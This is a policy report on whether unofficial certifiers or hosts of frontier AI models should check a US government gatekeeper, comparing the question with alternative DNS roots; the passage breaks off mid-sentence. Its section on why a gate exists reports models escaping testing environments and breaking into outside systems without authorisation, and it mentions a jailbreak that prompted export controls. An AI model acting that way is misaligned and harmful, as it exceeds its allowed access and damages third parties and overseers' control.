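# Should unofficial alternative registries for frontier AI models be permitted as a check on a dominant gatekeeper?

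## What is an alternative registry for AI models?

An alternative registry for AI models is a body that certifies or hosts models without authorization from whoever officially decides which models may be released. The idea matters now because governments have begun to make that decision for the most capable models, and a single approving authority may work slowly or in secret, or use its position against companies it dislikes. An unofficial registry could give developers and users a second opinion on a model, or another way to release or obtain it. It could also let a dangerous model avoid the only review in place.

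The proposal borrows from an earlier dispute about the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. The system starts from one official list, and around 2000 several companies ran unofficial lists beside it. Mueller (2001), in *Competing DNS Roots*, called such rivals a healthy outlet for abuses by the official list's manager. But the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of internet engineers, had argued in its *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) that the public system can have only one such list.

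### Models, weights and the gatekeeper

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, uses a similarly relative definition, so a model that qualifies this winter may no longer do so a year later.

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from another Washington think tank, describes weights as the parameters that scale the signals passing through the model's network, and so determine how an input becomes an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can cut off a customer or switch the model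 off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer can't cut off access to those copies or switch them off. A frontier model can also be open-weight, and that combination causes most of the difficulties discussed later in this report.

The gatekeeper is the body whose approval decides, in law or in practice, whether a frontier model may be released. It need not have a formal licensing power. In the United States, the executive branch has become the gatekeeper under a voluntary framework, which it had still not published by mid-October, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the technical testing.

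### Identifying, vouching, making available

A registry is a list that gives its entries a recognised status. It can be used to identify a model, vouch for it, or make it available. People who argue about registries often have different uses in mind.

Identification, the most modest of these, lets officials know that a system exists and whom to contact about it. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that every national government keep a central database of frontier models. Before deployment, developers would record details including the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the results of any safety tests. They deliberately left out licensing because they considered safety testing too immature to support it. Governments already had simpler lists. New York City began one in 2019 for the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and China requires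 developers of certain algorithms to file basic details within ten days of publication.

Vouching for a model means taking responsibility for a judgement that it meets some standard. An inspection certificate vouches for a car's brakes, whereas a number plate only identifies the car. Making a model available is a separate task, which involves storing it and letting others download or run it.

The jobs are separate in principle, but a single rule can combine them. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring companies that use frontier models to check that the models are registered, so that a developer who didn't register would lose sales. Under that rule, a list meant only to identify models would also control access to the market. An unofficial download site might challenge a gatekeeper, but an unofficial catalogue of model names would have little effect.

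### Certifiers and hosts

An alternative registry can be a certifier, a host, or both. A certifier tests or audits a model and publishes a judgement on it. A host stores a model and lets others download or run it.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private certifier that a government has licensed or designated to assess AI developers or their models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that every IVO finding should cover one version of a system in one stated setting, with a new review when the developer updates it. Whether an IVO counts as "unofficial" depends on who designated it. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate IVOs. If the gatekeeper that controls release is a federal body, an IVO designated by California would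 have official standing in the state but not with the gatekeeper.

The legal effect of a certifier's judgement matters more. An advisory certificate has no legal effect on release, while a rival approval is enough for release even if the gatekeeper has not approved the model. Suppose the gatekeeper holds back a model from Larkspur, an invented developer, because it fears the model would help people break into computer systems. Larkspur could release the model with a rival approval, but not with only an advisory certificate.

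- **Advisory certificate.** A university laboratory tests the model, finds that its safeguards hold, and publishes a report. Larkspur can show the report to the gatekeeper, to journalists or to a judge. The model stays unreleased.
- **Rival approval.** The law lets a developer release a model once either the gatekeeper or the laboratory has approved it. The laboratory publishes the same report, and Larkspur releases the model the next morning.

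The tests and the people are the same in both versions, and only the law differs. If Larkspur instead gave its weights to a host, such as an unofficial download site abroad, people could obtain the model without anyone having judged it.

Larkspur might also engage in certifier shopping, taking its model from laboratory to laboratory until one gave the answer it wanted. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them, since leniency wins repeat business. The gatekeeper can disregard a misleading report if certificates are advisory, but under rival approval the most lenient certifier in effect sets the standard for everyone.

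### How the DNS finds a name

When somebody types www.example.com into a browser, the browser sends the name to a resolver, software that often runs on the internet provider's network. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it reuses the stored answer. *Brief Overview of the Root Server System* (Conrad, 2020) describes what happens if it has no stored answers at all. The resolver first sends its query to a root server, a machine that holds a copy of the DNS root. The root is the list at the top of the system. It contains the top-level domains (TLDs), which are the last parts of internet names, such as .com or .biz, and the servers responsible for each. ISC's *Why Most People Haven't Heard of the DNS Root Server System* puts the number of entries at 1,450. The root server does not hold the address of example.com, so it returns a list of the servers responsible for .com. The resolver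 sends the same query to one of those and receives the servers for example.com, which supply the numeric address. If a name's TLD is missing from the root, the root server replies that the name does not exist, and the search ends.

The resolver first needs the root servers' addresses, which it takes from a local file. IANA's *Root Name Servers* lists the 13 official server names, whose operators include NASA, the University of Maryland and the company Verisign, and says that a resolver's operator typically configures a "root hints file" with their addresses. *Initializing a DNS Resolver with Priming Queries*, by Koch, Larson and Hoffman, says that in most cases the list comes from the software's vendor or distributor. An operator who prefers another root can put other addresses in the file. The Internet Architecture Board conceded that every full resolver in the world relies on the root servers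 "of its choice". An alternate root is a DNS root run without the authority of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the official one. Its additional names work only for people whose resolvers point to it. Mueller thought the real barrier was economic, because few people want a name that most internet users cannot reach, and few operators will switch to a root that hardly anyone uses.

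Mueller also sorted rival roots into three types by how their lists relate to the official list. The same types can describe approvals of AI models.

| Kind of rivalry | Between DNS roots | Between approvers of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition (Mueller's Type 1) | Each root carries the other's TLDs, so the lists are identical | Gatekeeper and rival accept each other's approvals |
| Additive competition (Type 2) | The rival copies the official list and adds new TLDs | The rival clears models on which the gatekeeper has not ruled |
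| Conflicting competition (Type 3) | The two roots assign the same TLD to different organisations | The rival clears a model that the gatekeeper has refused |

### How a rival could relieve the pressure

One way to check the gatekeeper is to publish a second opinion. If the gatekeeper gives no reasons, a competent outside report lets the developer, the press and the legislature see whether a refusal looks sensible. This requires only an advisory certificate, but the certifier needs adequate access to the model, which developers control. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that some developers limited what evaluators could see and gave them very little time.

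A rival registry can also let a model reach users when the gatekeeper has delayed or refused approval. This requires either that the law recognise the rival's approval or that the model be hosted beyond the gatekeeper's reach. In Mueller's account of the domain name system, a person who disliked ICANN's policy on disputes over names might avoid it by registering in an alternate root. He acknowledged that if ICANN fully recognised such a root, it would lose much of its ability to impose public policy on the domain name business. Developers could likewise use a rival AI registry to avoid good rules as well as bad ones, and it would be as useful to a developer with a reckless model as to one with a grievance.

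Finally, a rival might make the gatekeeper behave better just by existing, even if few people use the rival. Mueller's history contains a small test of this from November 2000, when ICANN's board was awarding new top-level domains. A consortium called Afilias wanted .web, which a company named Image Online Design was already running in an alternate root. Board member Vinton Cerf objected for that reason, and after a close vote Afilias received .info instead. Yet in the same round the board awarded .biz to a joint venture, although Leah Gallegos was already operating a .biz in an alternate root. The presence of a rival therefore influenced only one of two very similar decisions. Avoiding a name that a competitor already uses is also a narrower improvement than deciding faster or more fairly, which is what a frustrated AI developer would want.

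### What oversight means

Oversight here means knowing what is released, testing it beforehand, attaching conditions to its release, and being able to withdraw it. A register like the one McKernon and colleagues proposed would record what is released. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under a condition in June 2026, when it first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Two models were withdrawn the same month, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and the public lost access to them.

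Of these powers, withdrawal has the least support in recent state legislation. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such duty in any of the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

Different kinds of alternative registry affect oversight very differently. An advisory certificate leaves the gatekeeper with all its powers and adds another set of tests. A rival approval removes the gatekeeper's veto and most of its leverage to attach conditions, though the law could require certifiers to tell the gatekeeper which models they approve. An unofficial host of open weights does the most harm to the gatekeeper's ability to withdraw a model, because an order to take the file down doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

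The question is therefore whether the law should let bodies without the gatekeeper's authority publish judgements on frontier models, approve their release or host them, and on what terms. The answer may differ for each activity.

No one yet runs a registry of this kind with the power to clear a frontier model. Kalkar and colleagues list eight American laws and bills on private verifiers as of October 2026, and by their account none of them lets a verifier's finding replace the gatekeeper's approval. California's law does not require developers to use the IVOs that the state designates. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of how they handle catastrophic risks, but the audit does not amount to permission to release a model. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 does not give auditors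 the power to approve releases either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that external auditors will assess whether the companies' internal controls work. The companies have agreed to hire those auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

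## Who decides today whether a frontier model may be released?

In the United States, developers still decide when a frontier model is ready, but the White House can decide whether they may release it. No statute gives the White House this role, which it took on between April and August 2026 through a voluntary review scheme, an export-control order and a request to hold back a launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used almost the same phrase in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), so the label is used on more than one political side.

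### How the gate arose

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose exceptional cybersecurity skills also made it a potential tool for hackers. At first, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

The government soon asked to see models earlier. CAISI's new testing agreements with developers were reported on 5 May, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House postponed the signing because of worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President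 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure, but section 3 sets up a review of new models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for these steps:

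1. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, uses classified tests of hacking and related skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

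The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how much longer the public may have to wait. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous chiefly because it could help with biological weapons might fall outside the review. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under the order over a slow or unfair review.

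The export controls on Mythos and Fable came on 12 June, ten days after the signing. Such controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad. These also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, which Anthropic said was so complex to enforce that it had to shut the models down altogether, as Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute recounts in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026).

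A jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's guardrails, triggered the crackdown on Fable. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) writes that another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Anthropic said it had already tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If so, the official testers' favourable view did not protect Fable, and a certificate from an unofficial laboratory would hardly have protected it better.

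Fable was available again by 17 July, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. It now had tighter guardrails and redirected more requests to weaker models. Sexton notes that the administration did not explain why it had lifted the restrictions or which changes had made the model safe.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to stagger the release, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the limited preview more mildly, mentioning that it shared the partners' participation with the government but not that it sought approval. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to a news report that the Center for American Progress quotes. A leading company had waited for permission and received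 it while the clause against licensing was still in force, and it had waited at the stage for which the order sets no time limit.

By mid-July, the administration was also dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC. Constantin reported that both companies' partner lists required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

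The administration finished its framework for the reviews on 1 August, the last of the 60 days the order allowed. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House briefing, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration told them it would not publish the framework, which would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

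### What has changed since the autumn

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September did not change who makes the final decision on releasing a model. Besides the outside audits, its signatories accept monitoring inside the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

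The White House has moved closer to the technical work since October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

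CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two anonymous former officials. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from the connection. Both could happen, but a centre that reports to the White House is less able to contradict it.

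Developers have also held back models themselves. OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 in September because of security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its newest model, saying that without stronger safeguards the model was more likely to help bad actors or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei suggested that new legislation could let CAISSI determine when a pause is warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The House Democratic leader has said that AI regulation will be a top priority for the party's new majority in Congress. A statutory gatekeeper is therefore a real possibility in 2027, though no such law exists yet.

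### Why have a gate at all?

A real danger prompted the gate. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and some broke into real systems while pursuing a task. Mascellino writes that Anthropic alone had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Models that can break into systems by mistake can presumably also do so on request.

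Sexton argues that review should be compulsory. The United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and he sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. Developers can abandon a voluntary scheme at any time, and those least willing to submit a model may be the ones that most need checking. Under his proposal, a model that failed its review could not go on sale. Sexton concedes that catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks are still theoretical, but says the capabilities already exist, especially in hacking. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to CGTN (2026).

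There is also a practical argument for government involvement. Judging whether a model would help an attacker may require classified information, which Sexton expects private auditors to find harder to obtain than a government agency would. Even an honest, skilled and well-funded unofficial certifier could therefore miss a threat that only the intelligence services know about.

The comparison with cars also shows a weakness in the American arrangement. The agency that crash-tests cars publishes its results and sets national standards, as ABC News points out, whereas the AI centre has stopped publishing its research. Unlike carmakers, AI developers outside the August briefing can't find out what their next model must withstand.

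A check at the point of release would also have come too late to prevent this summer's incidents, because the models escaped while their developers were still testing them. Anthropic's latest delay goes further than a release check, since the company has restricted its own employees' use of the model. Johnson reports that it has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. Supporters of compulsory vetting therefore have a good argument for checking models before public release, but they need a separate argument for checking what happens inside the laboratory.

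### Is the gatekeeper too slow?

The two government delays on record so far were both shorter than Anthropic's latest voluntary delay. That is some evidence against the complaint that one small authority will keep useful models waiting.

| Model | Who held it back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Fable (Anthropic) | Commerce Department | From 12 June to 17 July at the latest, so no more than 35 days |
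| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days, from the limited preview to clearance |
| GPT-6.1 (OpenAI) | OpenAI | Planned release withdrawn in September |
| Newest model (Anthropic) | Anthropic | Six weeks from 30 November, possibly longer |

The figure for GPT-5.6 excludes any time the government spent on the model before 26 June. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in phases from 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Companies sometimes phase a launch for their own reasons, so that rollout is not evidence of a government delay.

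During the two government delays, OpenAI's customers waited 12 days for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they were already using and had no way of knowing when it would return. Londoño stresses the disruption to businesses around the world that depend on such models. For them, an unpredictable interruption may be worse than a longer wait with a known end.

The Commerce Department acted against Fable after a tip about a jailbreak, and the White House asked OpenAI to slow down when the launch was imminent. Neither delay came from a testing queue at CAISI, so more testers there would not obviously have shortened either one.

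The centre is nonetheless very small for the job. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Sexton gives a figure of $15 million and argues that Congress should provide at least $100 million. Turnover among directors has made the centre's work harder. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director.

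The most useful figures would be the number of models the centre has reviewed since June and the average wait. Outsiders cannot work these out, or tell whether a queue has formed, while the framework is secret and the centre publishes no reports.

The bottleneck is therefore mostly a prediction, though a reasonable one. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, notes that frontier models appear every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. If Congress made review compulsory and left the centre with $10 million or $15 million, a queue would probably form. Outside certifiers could help by adding people and computers. They could do much less about this summer's delays, which came from senior officials' decisions rather than a shortage of test results.

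### Is the gatekeeper abusing its position?

Critics also accuse the administration of running the release process unfairly. Some of their claims are on the record, some rely on anonymous sources, and some are warnings about what could happen.

Officials have confirmed that the framework exists but have declined to publish it, and the White House did not answer when Semafor asked why. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. On the same day, Senate Democrats complained of "unpredictable" governance, according to Gioino (2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the document. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had still not done so on 10 September. In October, Conner listed whether the framework prevents developers from sharing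 their models with foreign governments as one of the open questions.

Some secrecy is defensible. The tests are classified, and publishing exact thresholds could help a developer tune a model to score just below them. But the government could publish how long a review may last, who decides and how a developer can object without revealing the tests. Londoño dislikes the idea of an FDA for AI, yet he thinks the informal system may be worse, because a formal regulator would at least have to give public reasons and hear appeals. Sexton wants the compulsory vetting that Londoño opposes, but he makes a similar complaint about unexplained decisions.

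The order provides for the government and developers to jointly select the trusted partners who get early access. The claim that the government has the final say over each customer is less certain, because it depends largely on CNBC's two unnamed sources and on press reports about GPT-5.6. Either way, a bank with early access has a real advantage over one without it, because it can use a new model to find holes in its software some weeks before criminals get the same model.

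The dispute with Anthropic makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. The Defense Department has been fighting the company since February, and the administration has gone to court over its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The export controls came four months into that fight. Sexton says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable but met with a very different response. His source for the similarity compares the two models at coding, which is weak evidence that they were equally useful to hackers. He also does not report a comparable jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but asks what officials would have done had they heard of one.

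Other facts count against retaliation as the motive. Officials slowed OpenAI's next model two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, one of the administration's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. In May the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described Anthropic's blacklisting and Mythos as separate issues, according to a CNBC headline in Sexton's notes. But Michael is now one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which makes it harder to treat the two matters as separate.

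Officials withdrew a product based on what Londoño describes as verbal evidence, with no reported expert evaluation, and its maker had to negotiate in private to get it back. That is a serious failure of process even if every official acted in good faith.

Some evidence also suggests that the rules favour firms that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition that wrote to the White House argues that this entrenches the biggest laboratories. The exclusion is well documented, but the size of the advantage is unknown. A small developer whose models fall far below the threshold may lose nothing, but one approaching the frontier has to guess whether it needs a review and what would count against it. Semafor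 reported industry concern that firms without a briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme. The secrecy would then weaken the safety review as well as competition.

The most serious charges are still hypothetical. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic one. It also imagines that a president could block one company's model and approve that of a competitor in which his family has invested, or that officials could demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. These scenarios are hard to dismiss mainly because the list of partners is secret, so outsiders would not notice if one of them happened.

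An outside certifier could have tested Fable in June and published its findings, which would have made it harder for officials to rely on a verbal account. But only the government can publish the framework or the partner list.

### China and the European Union

China began with a register, its filing system for algorithms. Rules on generative AI from 2023 added a security assessment for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. Critics say this registration has become licensing, because in practice a company cannot launch until officials accept its filing. A compulsory register that lets officials refuse to list a model gives them a veto over its release, even if the law does not call it licensing.

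The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires providers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report serious incidents. CGTN, China's state broadcaster, contrasts these binding rules with the voluntary American approach. Providers do not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can later require them to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine them if they do not comply. An unofficial body in Europe would therefore not compete with an official approval process. It could help a provider show that it had met its duties, or give the Commission reason to doubt that it had.

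## How were alternative DNS roots tolerated or suppressed?

From 1996 onwards, a succession of entrepreneurs ran their own DNS roots as rivals to the official one. US authorities did not treat this as a crime in itself, and the one operator in this history who went to jail had diverted other people's traffic. Most rivals had so few users that officials could leave them alone. Conflict arose when ICANN wanted to create a TLD that somebody was already selling in an alternative root.

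### AlterNIC and the 1997 diversion

In the mid-1990s one company, Network Solutions, registered all names ending in .com, .net and .org under a contract with the US government, through a service called InterNIC. It had begun to charge $50 a year for each name, and Mueller dates the first organised alternate root to shortly afterwards. Jon Postel, the engineer who informally managed the DNS root, had drafted a plan for hundreds of new TLDs to compete with .com, but it stalled in disputes over fees and over who had the right to decide.

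Eugene Kashpureff wanted to add TLDs such as .firm, .web and .xxx, Tech Monitor reported in 1998. He founded AlterNIC in March 1996 as a forum where companies could advertise their own TLDs, according to another Tech Monitor story. *DNS Evolution*, APNIC Labs' survey of alternative naming systems, says that AlterNIC's root carried a few dozen extra TLDs and that its names cost half as much as Network Solutions'.

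In July 1997 Kashpureff went much further and diverted people looking for InterNIC to AlterNIC's website. Name servers store the answers they receive, and he exploited a weakness in their software to plant false ones, so servers around the world gave out his computer's address as InterNIC's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eugene E. Kashpureff Pleaded Guilty to Unleashing Software on the Internet* (1998) dates the diversions to 10–14 July and 21–24 July, and says they interrupted service for tens of thousands of users. These users had not chosen AlterNIC's root, and the diversions hindered them from registering names with InterNIC, Kashpureff's main competitor.

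Network Solutions filed a civil suit. *Internic takes Alternic to court* (Wood, 1997) relays a news report in which Kashpureff said he had switched off the diversion when the company's lawyer called. Some name servers could still send people to AlterNIC after that. Kashpureff apologised publicly and settled with Network Solutions in August, but the FBI obtained a warrant, and he went to jail in Toronto on 31 October, according to Praxagora (1997).

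He pleaded guilty to computer fraud the following March. He could have received five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but the court gave him two years' probation and fined him $100. By then he had handed control of AlterNIC to investors to repay debts, and many of the companies behind its TLDs had shunned him and joined official discussions about new TLDs.

The case is weak evidence that officials wanted to suppress alternate roots. AlterNIC had existed for sixteen months before the first diversion, and Kashpureff pleaded guilty over the diversions, not the extra TLDs.

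### Name.Space asks to join the official root

pgMedia, the predecessor of Name.Space, began taking registrations in late 1996 under about 530 top-level domains, including .forpresident and .formayor. Most internet users could not reach the names, so on 11 March 1997 the company asked Network Solutions to add its top-level domains to the official root.

Judge Katzmann (2000) described what happened next in *Name.space, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.*, a federal appeals court ruling in New York. Network Solutions referred the request to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the office through which Postel worked. IANA replied that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create a TLD without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions then asked the National Science Foundation, its contracting agency, for permission to start accepting applications. The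 agency refused on 25 June, three and a half months after Name.Space made its request, and told the company to add no TLDs while the government reviewed its policy.

Name.Space had sued nine days after making its request. It accused Network Solutions of abusing a monopoly and, later, the National Science Foundation of violating its right to free speech. It lost both claims. Katzmann held that antitrust law did not apply to this refusal because the government had ordered it. But he declined to give Network Solutions a general immunity, which might have protected it and other private DNS operators from liability for future anticompetitive conduct. A private gatekeeper that shut out a rival on its own initiative could therefore still face an antitrust case.

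### Forty-seven applications and seven new TLDs

ICANN took on the job of coordinating new TLDs in late 1998, but it did not invite applications until August 2000. Each applicant had to pay a nonrefundable fee of $50,000. Under Postel's 1996 plan, applicants would have paid $10,000, and only if they succeeded.

ICANN's *TLD Application Review* (2000) records 47 applications. ICANN returned two because they came without the fee, and a third applicant withdrew over a disagreement about confidentiality, which left 44. *Consortium of Registrars Seeks to Operate New TLDs*, a news story from the day after the deadline, put the number of TLDs requested above 150, while Mueller says it was nearly 300. Name.Space alone asked for 118.

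In November 2000 ICANN approved seven new top-level domains. None went to Name.Space or to Image Online Design, the company that ran .web in an alternate root. A year later only two of the seven were working, because the other winners were still negotiating their contracts.

ICANN presented its limit on new top-level domains (TLDs) as a precaution. Vinton Cerf, a member of its board, told Congress in February 2001 that nobody had ever introduced so many global TLDs at once, and that the results of this "experiment" would guide later decisions. Cerf's concern may have been sincere, but Froomkin and Lemley (2001), in *ICANN and Antitrust*, could find no technical study that supported the limit. They traced it to a working group in which some members wanted a very large number of new TLDs and others wanted none. The group compromised on six to ten, followed by an evaluation.

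Despite the shortage, few people switched to alternate roots. Mueller cites an estimate that only 0.3% of the world's name servers pointed to them in mid-2000. He blames their operators' lack of money, poor business practices and inability to work together, as well as the difficulty of selling names that most people cannot reach. Many would-be operators also stopped promoting alternate roots once ICANN's creation gave them hope of an official TLD.

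ICANN used companies' hope of getting an official TLD as leverage against alternative roots. The first of nine considerations in its *Criteria for Assessing TLD Proposals* (2000) was the stability of the internet, which included a statement that a new TLD should not "create alternate root systems". Froomkin and Lemley describe this as a prime requirement that applicants demonstrate their proposals would not enable competing roots. ICANN's own wording is a little softer, and it did review applications from Name.Space and Image Online Design, both of which were already outside the official root. Still, companies that wanted one of the few official TLDs now had a good reason to avoid alternative roots, so ICANN could discourage those roots without taking anybody to court.

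### Why .web survived and .biz did not

At its November 2000 meeting, ICANN's board avoided a clash over .web but created one over .biz. *Skeptical Applicants Await ICANN TLD Report*, a news story published shortly before the decision, reported that Image Online Design had been registering .web names since 1996 and had more than 20,000 name holders. The .biz in the alternate roots had only 297 names.

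That second figure comes from ICANN's *Keeping the Internet a Reliable Global Public Resource* (2001), which ICANN wrote in its own defence. Karl Denninger started the alternate .biz in 1996 and abandoned it in 1998. Leah Gallegos's company, Atlantic Root Network, later took it over. ICANN says the company began accepting public registrations on 23 October 2000, three weeks after ICANN's deadline for applications. By the time of the board's decision, five people held all 297 names, and the company's president held 178 of them. ICANN concluded that the company was trying to claim .biz in advance without going through ICANN's process.

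Mueller's account is more favorable to Gallegos than ICANN's. He says she took over .biz in the spring of 2000, well before ICANN called for bids, whereas ICANN says she did so around the time it received the first expressions of interest, in July. Even if Mueller's dates are right, hardly anyone would have lost a working name when ICANN gave .biz to someone else, while reassigning .web would have affected thousands of people.

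The board did not turn this difference into a rule. Hans Kraijenbrink, a board member who opposed Cerf over .web, argued that ICANN should recognise no claim from outside its own process. He lost the vote on .web, but the board's decision on .biz followed his principle. An alternate TLD operator could not tell from these decisions how many customers it would need for ICANN to take its claim seriously.

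Gallegos told Congress in February 2001 that ICANN was driving her out of business. ICANN did not add Image Online Design's .web to the official root, but encouraged the company to wait for another round. When that round came in 2012, the company sued ICANN.

### The Open Root Server Confederation

The Open Root Server Confederation copied the official root and added top-level domains from other sources, so its users could still reach every ordinary website. ICANN could safely ignore it because anyone who didn't use it would notice no difference.

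Some engineers thought that was the right response. Vixie, in *Putting Multiple Root Nameserver Issue to Rest*, a blog post with comments from 2005 and 2006, called people who claimed to have made several roots work "scam artists". He wrote of the companies selling alternate TLDs, "Leave them alone and they'll die off." Karl Auerbach, whom internet users had elected to ICANN's board, replied that he had run machines and networks on other roots for many years, had watched for damage to the answers they stored, and had found none. His experience counts against the fear that any contact with an alternate root would corrupt a network, though he was one careful expert running his own machines.

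In the same exchange, Vixie announced that he had joined the Open Root Server Network. Unlike the similarly named ORSC, this network used independent servers to publish the official list. Vixie still supported a single set of names and opposed rival TLDs, but he did not object to people outside ICANN running root servers.

ICANN's own advisers also preferred to leave alternate roots alone. In June 2001 the council that advised ICANN on domain names voted 12 to 9 against setting up a working group on them and asked two other ICANN bodies for advice instead. Moments later it rescinded the vote and declared the subject outside its scope. The following month ICANN's president issued, without a board vote, ICP-3, a policy endorsing a single authoritative root.

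### New.net pays for an audience

New.net was much better funded, with backing from the investment firm Idealab. Its founders had applied unsuccessfully for TLDs in ICANN's 2000 round. *Idealab Sets Up Domain Registration Business*, a report on the launch in March 2001, says the company offered names under 20 TLDs, including .kids, .xxx and .mp3, at $25 a year. Its chief executive, Dave Hernand, said frustration with ICANN's slowness was part of the reason for starting it.

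Earlier alternate roots had waited for people to change their settings. New.net offered three ways to reach its names:

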